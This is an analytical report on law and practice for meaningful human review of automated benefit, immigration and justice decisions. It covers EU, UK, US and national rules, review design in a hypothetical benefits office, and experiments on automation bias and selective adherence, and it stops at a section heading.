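Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer what role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who loses a benefit could use the explanation to prepare an appeal, but Article 86 does not entitle them to speak to an official or receive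 a new decision.

The GDPR gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

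#### Which benefit systems the AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act would probably not cover the software that stopped the woman's benefit in March. The software compared two wage figures using rules that people had written, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out such rules. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it does not depend on whether the software counts as AI. An agency therefore cannot conclude from the AI Act alone that no human is required.

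An AI system on the Act's high-risk list can also be exempt from that classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. A model that scores individual claimants for fraud in order to reduce or revoke their benefits would therefore remain high-risk even if an official reviewed every score.

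Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 that also set fixed dates for the duty to inform people under Article 26(11) (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). The Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties, but it depends on that chapter's classification, so a claimant would struggle to rely on it before those duties start.

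#### Federal and state rules in the United States

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs how most federal agencies use AI. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects things such as civil rights, safety or access to critical government services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. Agencies must test these systems, train the people who use them, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal.

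An agency could still dispute whether an output was a *principal* basis or one factor among several. The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements in some circumstances. It is an instruction to agencies, so someone who loses a benefit would probably have to sue under another law.

States administer many American benefits, including unemployment insurance and food assistance, and the memorandum largely does not cover their own use of AI. In 2024, New York's legislature passed an unusually demanding law for state agencies, the LOADinG Act. As passed, it barred agencies from using automated decision-making systems in areas such as public assistance without continued "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have the authority to change its decisions.

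The governor signed the act in December 2024, but amendments in early 2025 refocused it on an inventory of state AI systems, disclosure of tools used in employment decisions, and protection for state employees. The widely quoted 2024 definition of human review may no longer apply, so anyone advising a New York benefit agency should check the amended law.

The main rules differ most in what happens when an official takes a real part in the decision:

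| Rule | When it applies | Does it still apply if an official takes a real part? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Software issues the entire administrative act | No | A law permits automation, and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment |
| France, decision 2018-765 DC | An algorithm is the sole basis | Mostly no, but the duty to disclose the algorithm remains | A detailed explanation, and no algorithm that revises its own rules unchecked |
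| Italy, judgment 8472 of 2019 | An algorithm contributes to a significant decision | Yes | A human who can confirm or refute the result |
| Canada, federal directive | Software assists or replaces an official's judgement | Yes | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision is solely automated | No, except where SCHUFA applies | An exception, such as an authorising law with safeguards |
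| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | No | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for benefits | High-risk AI makes or supports the decision | Yes | Capable human oversight, notice and an explanation |
| US, M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact federal decision | Yes | Human oversight and, where appropriate, human review and appeal |

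### What the Digital Omnibus would change in Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. This proposal is separate from the one in the package that postponed the AI Act's duties. Article 22 is currently phrased as a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The new text would state that a significant decision may be solely automated only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. These three conditions are the same as in the current article.

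The Commission would also make the contract condition easier to meet. An organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Benefit agencies normally rely on a different condition, authorisation by law, which would stay the same.

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper representing Austrian workers' interests, describes the proposal as a move away from the current general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. This concern is strongest for contracts, where the Commission would make automation easier to justify. The new opening sentence may matter less, since a decision allowed *only* under certain conditions is still forbidden otherwise.

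The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Their press release, *Digital Omnibus* (EDPS, 2026), lists the change to Article 22 among those that need "fine-tuning", not those that raise significant concerns. It calls for clarification to make the change "meaningful and legally sound". *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the two bodies want the article to retain the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice has clarified it.

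Member states in the Council initially went further in resisting the Commission. Their first compromise draft, from February, appeared to drop the Commission's redesign of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org, also found that the draft would remove the Commission's plan on fully automated decisions.

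A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, brought back part of the Commission's plan. It restored the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, with its three exceptions. It also provided for human intervention in contract and consent cases, as Article 22 does now. But its preamble still appeared to accept that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it, which would leave room for companies to automate more decisions.

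The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries by the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and by the technology law association SCL cover changes to access requests, data breaches and pseudonymised data but do not mention Article 22, so they do not show whether the Council kept the May wording, removed the easier contract condition or decided not to amend the article. An organisation whose plans depend on that condition would need to check the text of the Council's mandate before relying on any summary.

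The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. Negotiations between them cannot begin until Parliament does. The Commission's proposal and the May draft would both keep the word "solely", so both would leave the gap for decisions with some human involvement. For now, the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies, and a benefit agency still has to ask whether its official has any real influence on the result.

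## Designing the review

Suppose a benefits office compares wage records for all its claimants, and its software recommends stopping payment in 10,000 cases a month. An officer must approve each stop before it takes effect, and the office has decided that the officers are there to correct errors. Each officer has 120 hours a month for this work. The time allowed per case determines how many officers the office needs and what they can do:

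| Time per case | Hours a month | Officers | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,000 | 42 | Opening the payroll entry and the claimant's file, reading recent letters, making one telephone call, writing reasons |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 9 | Comparing the wage figures, checking the name and number, searching the file for a declaration, recording a decision |

An officer with six minutes could find out that the payroll entry belongs to someone else with the same name. But the officer would probably have to phone someone to find out that a former employer paid the woman's holiday pay late, and there is no time for that. Six minutes is an average, so an officer who settles half the cases in two minutes has ten for each of the others. That is still very little time to read a file, reach the woman and write down what she says.

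The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, and notes that the amount depends on the question. Confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. In the benefits office, checking a wage figure is quicker than deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a late declaration. The Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention in March 2025, also said that time pressure, like unclear interfaces, can distort an official's assessment.

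Time is only one of the things that organisations take for granted. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two are about the software: that it will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about people and software together:

- automation does not influence human judgement
- a process with a human supervisor is not automated
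- the reviewer has the authority to decide
- people and machines work better in combination
- the reviewer has the means to override the system
- explanations improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a poor system

The remaining three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, can do it, and have intentions that fit the role. An office can adopt any of them without noticing if it leaves a design choice to whoever installs the software.

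### Which cases go to an officer

Reviewing only adverse decisions, where many agencies would start, would not reduce the number of reviews in this office, because all 10,000 recommendations are to stop someone's money. It would also miss harm from decisions that nobody has labelled adverse, for example if the same software calculates benefits and underpays a tenant by forty euros a month.

The office could instead have nine officers spend thirty minutes on each of 2,000 cases and let the other 8,000 stops go ahead. It might pick the 2,000 cases in which the software reports the most uncertainty, but the software may report little uncertainty about a wage figure that is wrong. A manager who is short of staff can also reduce the number of "uncertain" cases by changing one setting.

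A random sample avoids both problems and gives the office a fair estimate of how often the software is wrong. The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review, but warns that it usually finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't protect people outside the sample. The EDPS also recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or confidence is low. There would still be a four in five chance that nobody looked at the woman's file before her rent was due, and the 8,000 unreviewed stops would legally count as solely automated decisions.

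A better use of limited staff might be to give every case six minutes and let officers refer one in ten for another thirty. That takes 1,500 hours a month, or 13 officers. It depends on officers being able to refer a case without justifying the extra half hour, and it can't help with errors that are undetectable in the first six minutes.

The office could also have two officers review a case, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". The second officer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer. Separate decisions are more independent, because an officer checking a colleague's approval may defer to the colleague, just as the colleague may have deferred to the software. Two thirty-minute reviews of every case would require 84 officers, so the office would probably reserve double review for cases where someone could lose their home because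 of a wrong stop.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

To reduce automation bias, the EDPS suggests that officials could record their own decision before they see the software's, if the work is not urgent. It mentions radiology, where some clinicians judge an image before they receive the recommendation. Comparing the official's first decision with the final one also shows how often the recommendation changed the official's mind.

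In the benefits office, however, officers see only cases in which the software has recommended a stop, so they know the recommendation before they open the file. If the office mixed in 1,000 files without that recommendation, officers would need another 500 hours to review them at thirty minutes each, and they could still assume that ten out of every eleven files came with a recommendation to stop.

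The office could get some of the benefit by asking the officer "What did this person earn in March, and when did she report it?" instead of "Is this stop correct?" The officer would then have to check the records and would be less likely to simply say yes. The screen could show the software's wage figure only after the officer has entered one. This would take longer than approving a recommendation, and six minutes would rarely be enough for a long file.

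### Records, reasons and confidence scores

An officer who sees only two wage figures can confirm that they differ, which the software has already found. To find an error, the officer needs records that the software did not use, such as the woman's letters, forms that nobody has typed in yet, and the employer's telephone number.

The EDPS also wants systems to give reviewers a clear rationale and a confidence score. For black-box models, some methods estimate how much each input contributed to a result, or what would have had to differ to change it. An officer might learn that two changes of address raised a claimant's fraud score. The officer could then look into the moves, but people move for many reasons unrelated to fraud.

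Explanations can also do harm. The EDPS points out that they tend to describe how a system handles ordinary cases and may not reveal that it handles the case under review badly. In one experiment it cites, clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Confidence scores have a similar problem because they are easy to misread. A score of 95% might mean that the payroll entry and the benefit file almost certainly belong to the same person, but an officer could take it to mean a 95% chance that the woman hid her wages. The screen should state what the score measures, and the office should check that results with a score of 95% are right about 95% of the time.

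Wording and layout matter too. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can lead a reviewer to accept a result hastily, and that too much information can overload them. Instead of a red banner reading "probable undeclared income", the screen could show "Payroll shows 1,400 euros for March; no matching declaration found", which gives the officer the evidence and leaves the conclusion open.

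### When a language model writes the summary

An officer cannot read a thirty-page file in six minutes, so an office with nine officers has a reason to have a language model summarise it. The summary could help the woman, because if her letter about the hospital is on page 23, an officer in a hurry may never reach it, but a good summary would mention it at the top.

Suppose a claimant wrote, "I was in hospital until the 20th and sent the form the day I came home", and the summary given to the officer reads, "Claimant declared the wages late." The summary is true but leaves out her reason. Without a summary, the officer would at least know which pages they had not read.

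The summary also changes what the officer reviews. An officer who reads the file can compare the recommendation with independent evidence. If software produces both the recommendation and the account of the evidence, both can contain the same error, particularly when the same model writes both or when the model is given the recommendation before it summarises the file. A summary written to explain why a benefit should stop will probably favour stopping it.

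Linking each statement to the page it came from lets the officer check quickly for inventions and misreadings. It doesn't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The office can reduce that risk by:

- showing the claimant's own letters and messages in full beside the summary
- listing every document in the file, including any the model could not read
- keeping the recommendation out of the material that the model summarises
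- saving the summary as the officer saw it, so that an appeal body can compare it with the file

These measures use up some of the time that the summary saves. If the office sets the six-minute limit on the assumption that officers will read only the summary, they will have no time to open the links.

### Speaking to the affected person

A telephone call can reveal facts that are not in any file, such as the funeral that the woman worked to pay for. It can also introduce facts that should not count, such as an accent or a nervous manner, neither of which is evidence about wages. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues observe in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) that a caseworker who meets someone has information that the algorithm lacks, and may use it to make a better decision or to act on a prejudice.

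For an office that wants to correct errors, a sensible compromise is a call with a few fixed questions, which ask whether the person recognises the employer, what the payment was for, and whether and how they reported it. The officer should also allow answers that fit none of these questions, and write them down.

Some people will not answer the call, perhaps because they are at work, afraid of an unknown number, or unable to follow the conversation without an interpreter. If the office treats silence as agreement, they could lose the benefit for not answering. It would be fairer to send a letter and keep paying until the deadline for a reply, although the office will then overpay some people who did hide their wages.

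Officers could also call the recipient only when they are inclined to stop the payment. This saves time without removing the protection, since people whose payments continue don't need a hearing. But it works only if officers are willing to change their minds after the call.

### Authority and protection when officers disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

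The EDPS adds that reviewers may hesitate to override the system for fear of the consequences, especially if the system later proves right. In the benefits office, an officer who wrongly keeps a payment going creates an overpayment that is attributed to the officer, while one who wrongly approves a stop can say that the software recommended it. Unless the office treats the two mistakes alike, its officers have a personal reason to approve stops.

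The office could let officers reject a recommendation without a manager's permission. The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of an error in the system, the procedures and the workload before blaming the person who missed it. Sam Nutt (2025), of the London Office of Technology and Innovation, writes that London councils increasingly name a frontline officer as the human in the loop. He doubts that it is fair to hold these officers liable for checking AI, but says it is an open question who should be liable instead.

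#### How the Home Office's IPIC tool makes rejecting harder

The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that applies rules to people's immigration records and recommends what officials should consider next. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool under freedom of information law.

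Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject an automated recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these differences push officials with heavy caseloads towards accepting recommendations.

A rule like this would have a large effect in the benefits office. If reading a case takes four minutes and explaining a rejection takes three, an officer who accepts finishes early, while one who rejects runs a minute over. The time limit for changes also matters, because it leaves an official who approved something too quickly with less time to correct the mistake.

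The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling by the UK's information regulator, records the Home Office's reply to some of this. The Home Office states that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. It adds that accepting a recommendation does not put it into effect, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this account and found support for it in the redacted user guides.

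That evidence supports the Home Office, but the Commissioner was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not whether its reviews were adequate. These points also don't contradict what Privacy International found. The Home Office could have no target for rejections and still have one for finished cases. The entry in the casework system does make accepting more work, but it protects the person only if someone reconsiders the case at that stage.

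The two sides also disagree about what IPIC affects. Privacy International found references in training materials to bail conditions and to "returns", meaning deportations. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool recommends which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail, and the Commissioner agreed. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a recommendation to consider someone for return determines whose file an official opens without deciding whether to deport them.

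Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, dated 18 August 2025, takes the dispute to the same regulator, with redacted manuals and training guides attached. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint claims that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for people affected by IPIC say that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. Nobody can then check whether those officials thought about the case, though the lack of reasons doesn't prove that they didn't.

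When officials reject a recommendation, it is useful to ask why, because their answers can help the developers find out what went wrong. The benefits office could keep this advantage by asking for one sentence of evidence whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. "Payslip shows holiday pay for December" and "Claimant confirmed March wages by telephone" take about the same time to write.

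### Limiting how often officers may disagree

Managers may instead worry that officers will replace a consistent system with their own preferences. They could cap the share of recommendations officers may change. Tschiatschek and colleagues examine such a cap in a formal model, using employment services as their example. In the model, a strategic decision-maker, such as a ministry, chooses the algorithm, and a practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker, decides each case after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

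The ministry gives each available algorithm A a score:

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g is the main objective, such as accuracy. Each ρ measures something else the ministry cares about, such as women's unemployment, and each w is the weight the ministry gives that measure. The ministry picks the algorithm with the highest score.

If caseworkers could change every recommendation, the ministry's choice of algorithm would guarantee nothing, so the model lets them change at most a share ε. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the ministry can still choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores what the caseworkers will do.

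Suppose a ministry is choosing between two algorithms. Algorithm 1 is right in 92% of cases and algorithm 2 in 90%, and caseworkers may change 5% of the recommendations. Algorithm 2 makes obvious mistakes, such as confusing people with the same name, and the caseworkers use every change to correct one, so the final decisions are right in 95% of cases. Algorithm 1's mistakes look just like its correct answers, so the caseworkers can't find them and accuracy stays at 92%. The ministry should therefore buy algorithm 2, even though it is less accurate before review.

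The proof shows that such a case can exist, not that it is common. But it gives buyers a reason to ask a supplier whether an officer with the file open could recognise the system's mistakes. If a ministry does not know how its caseworkers will behave, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm that does best when caseworkers make the worst changes they can. This is very cautious, since few caseworkers try to make every decision worse.

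They also ran a simulation to see how much a small cap on the share of decisions reviewers may change restrains them. It used a public dataset of 506 entries on housing in Boston, with no caseworkers or benefit records. Their models predicted whether house prices were above the median, while trying to keep the predictions independent of the share of Black residents and the property tax rate. Models with a wide range of weights for these two aims differed in no more than 1% of their decisions, or about five of the 506. They conclude that a reviewer who may change even 1% of decisions can determine which values the system serves. The result could also mean that the weights made little difference in this dataset.

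In another simulation, the researchers corrected randomly chosen predictions to match the recorded outcomes. As they made more corrections, the results became less fair on their two measures. They attribute this to bias in the data. Likewise, an officer could be right about each claimant and still contribute to a pattern across groups that isn't visible in any single file. The researchers propose showing caseworkers continuously updated figures on everyone's decisions. That might help, but an officer who knows that the office has stopped too many young men's benefits still has to decide the next young man's case on its facts.

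For the benefits office, a strict cap looks like a mistake. A 1% cap would let officers reject 100 recommendations a month. If a faulty payroll import produced 400 wrong stops, they would have to let 300 go ahead even if they had spotted every one, and the review would be nominal for those 300 people. Tschiatschek and colleagues themselves recommend setting clear limits on the caseworker's role and carefully examining the reasons when someone often departs from the algorithm. A threshold that triggered such an examination would have exposed the faulty import while still letting officers reject all 400 wrong stops.

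### Training and targets

The EDPS recommends teaching reviewers how the system works and what it can't do. It also recommends showing them cases in which the system was wrong, since seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Reviewers should know which kind of error matters more. The benefits office, for example, should tell its officers whether it is worse to stop a rightful payment or to continue a wrongful one. Reviewers also need criteria for using any discretion the law leaves them.

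The supplier can explain the software, but it has an interest in presenting the failures as rare. Experienced caseworkers can better teach new officers how a late payslip or an untyped form appears in the records. The office could involve both and choose the failed cases itself.

Targets can undo the training officers receive. If a manager expects 20 decisions in two hours, officers have six minutes for each, even if the procedure includes a telephone call. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which staff tended to put their employer's interests above fairness, whether or not the employer had stated those interests. An officer who knows that the office has promised the finance ministry a certain amount in savings may approve stops without being told to. It would therefore be safer if reviewers reported to someone not responsible for the savings, and if outside auditors examined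 the reviewers' workload as well as the software.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. Airport security staff face this problem when checking X-ray images of luggage, so some scanners insert pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments, then show operators whether they caught the weapons. The EDPS suggests adapting the idea for human oversight. The benefits office could plant invented files with known errors among the real ones and give officers their results privately, as training. A hundred such files a month would take 50 hours at thirty minutes each, less than half of one officer's time.

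## Experiments on whether reviewers correct errors

The benefits office knows which of its planted files contain errors, so it can count how many its officers catch. Researchers who study human review also need to know where the errors are, so they usually invent the whole case. Occasionally they find a real office where software went wrong and work out afterwards what it should have shown. Reviewers appeared to perform worse in several of the invented cases than in some of the real ones, but the two kinds of research rarely measured the same thing.

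### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, an officer stops the woman's benefit even though her payslip for late holiday pay is in the file. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Much of the early evidence comes from airline cockpits, where pilots relied on automated warnings instead of doing their own checks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite earlier research showing that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on software, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces the bias.

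People also make the opposite mistake. After seeing software err, they may ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where there is a fact to discover, such as an illness or a fault in a machine, and algorithm aversion in forecasts, such as how well a student will do. The housing benefit match involves a fact to discover, because the woman either earned 1,400 euros in March or did not. A score for the risk that someone will commit fraud next year is a forecast, and nobody can check it against the file.

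Selective adherence means following a machine's advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. An office can easily miss it if it looks only at how often officers override the machine. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations to stop a benefit, 10 of which are wrong. The first officer rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second rejects 10 correct ones, all about claimants who remind him of his neighbours, and approves the rest. Both have an override rate of 10%, but only the first has corrected any errors.

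### Dutch civil servants and police officers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for both biases. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 citizens, gave the same result.

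Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias, but they define it narrowly, so a participant who wrongly deferred to algorithms and experts alike would not count as biased. The concern at the benefits office is whether a wrong decision to stop benefits goes ahead. It hardly matters to the woman whether the officer would have deferred to a colleague as well.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

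The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but they might instead have been fairer all along, or quicker to guess what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal was the reason, the effect could fade as people forget it.

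Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers a more familiar task. Each officer read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers had learned from interviews which place matched officers' professional judgement. Officers said, for instance, that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by fast car along a highway, so they would expect to intercept them near the highway.

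The survey went to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one scenario, which gave 294 responses. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason. Officers then rated how far they trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the place officers expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
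| AI recommends the other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendation more, by a little under 0.4 points in the main analysis. The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, though this result was only just statistically significant.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The ratings don't fully support this, since officers still rated the unexpected recommendations above the midpoint of 4. The experiment also had no right answer, so an officer who refused to move away from the highway might have been correcting a bad recommendation or repeating a habit. The researchers left out a group that received no recommendation, because it did not help to test their hypotheses, so their analysis cannot show how many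 officers would have gone to the highway without one.

They see a benefit in the result, because officers who rely on their own judgement can reject bad advice. They also see a danger, because these officers will not correct errors that agree with their prejudices, and advice from a fair system will not correct those prejudices.

### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a much larger experiment. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a "generic" system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

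The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias, but that people's existing biases still influenced their decisions. Using a better system therefore helped more than the reviewers did, although the reviewers limited its benefit.

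Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, people who ignored the advice completely would still have agreed with it about half the time, so 55% could reflect little reliance. According to an earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers largely ignored the AI. If so, automation bias is a poor explanation for the discrimination that remained. The professionals may have been unable to tell which advice was unfair, and replaced some of it with unfair choices of their own.

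The experiment is good evidence that an agency should not expect reviewers to find bias that is visible only across many decisions. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch errors visible in a single file, such as a wage figure recorded under the wrong name.

### When the scores in Allegheny County were wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues had a rare chance to study wrong outputs in a real office. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone line for reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's administrative records.

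For each child, the tool estimates the chance that the county will later remove the child from home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. Screeners see the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, the screen marks an investigation as "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

Some time after launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the tool. For example, some database queries had returned zero when a family did have a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 and leave out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

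The screeners had taken the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterward it chose more of the cases with high scores. Among cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Nor had they followed it blindly. Their decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on their screens. The difference was clearest when the tool had underestimated the risk:

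| Cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases that received services |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because a different official, a social worker who had visited the family, decided whether to offer services. The screeners had therefore picked out cases that looked serious to someone who had seen the home, and had not just been more nervous about some families.

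Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory". They were rightly more sceptical of cases given that label by mistake, but still investigated 57% of them. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since a caller can report something alarming about a family with a low score. Below the top of the scale, screeners treated families much the same whether the score was correct or too high.

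#### What the screeners corrected

The screeners could have made good decisions without noticing the fault. They could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history even when the tool read it as zero. A screener who saw three earlier reports of neglect would take the call seriously whatever the score was. Good individual decisions therefore do not guarantee that anyone will report a broken system. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

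In the study, a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. The screeners made up for bad data, but this does not show that they could improve on the tool when it worked as designed.

The recalculated scores may also reflect information added after the call. Officials update the records as they learn more about a case, for instance when they change their minds about who harmed the child. If an investigation led to such changes, the recalculated score could partly reflect the decision to investigate, making the screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates are unlikely to have affected the scores as much as the database fault did, but an ideal study would have saved the correct data at the time of the call.

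#### Racial disparities in the same office

Cheng and colleagues (2022) also studied Allegheny County, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The workers said they looked at each case as a whole and adjusted for things the algorithm could not take into account.

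This seems to contradict the European experiment, in which reviewers did not prevent discrimination. One possible reason is that the screeners had information from the call and the family's records, and knew from daily work where the score was likely to be wrong. But a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the decisions were more accurate, because screeners could have passed over children whom the county should have investigated. The comparison is also with a policy of always following the score, although the county had introduced the tool to support its screeners.

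De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, with no sign that the tool had made disparities significantly better or worse. Together, the two studies suggest that the screeners kept the algorithm from widening the racial gap, but not that decisions became much fairer than they had been before the tool.

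### Judges with and without a risk score

Allegheny County did not, and ethically could not, choose at random which families would receive a wrong score. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw a score. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, predicts whether someone under arrest will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge uses it when deciding whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail.

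*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases from this trial and found that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how people behaved after release.

In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked how often each arrangement in the same trial led to the wrong decision. They could not count the mistakes directly, because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. Because cases were randomly assigned to come with a score or not, they could still estimate the *difference* in mistakes between the judge alone and the judge with the score. For the algorithm alone, they could calculate a range.

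The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. Replacing the judge with a language model gave a similarly poor result. These findings matter for agencies that assume software predicts better than officials do, but they do not show a reviewer catching errors. The judge may have decided well because the score had so little effect on the decisions.

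Judges can exercise such independence unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's 2019 working paper on bail in Kentucky, which found that a risk score widened the racial gap in incarceration. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This looks like selective adherence outside the laboratory.

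Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in Maryland where people had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the findings, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The screeners, by contrast, were better at noticing when a score was too low. Reviewers can evidently be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other, so an agency should measure the two separately.

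### What a hundred experiments show on average

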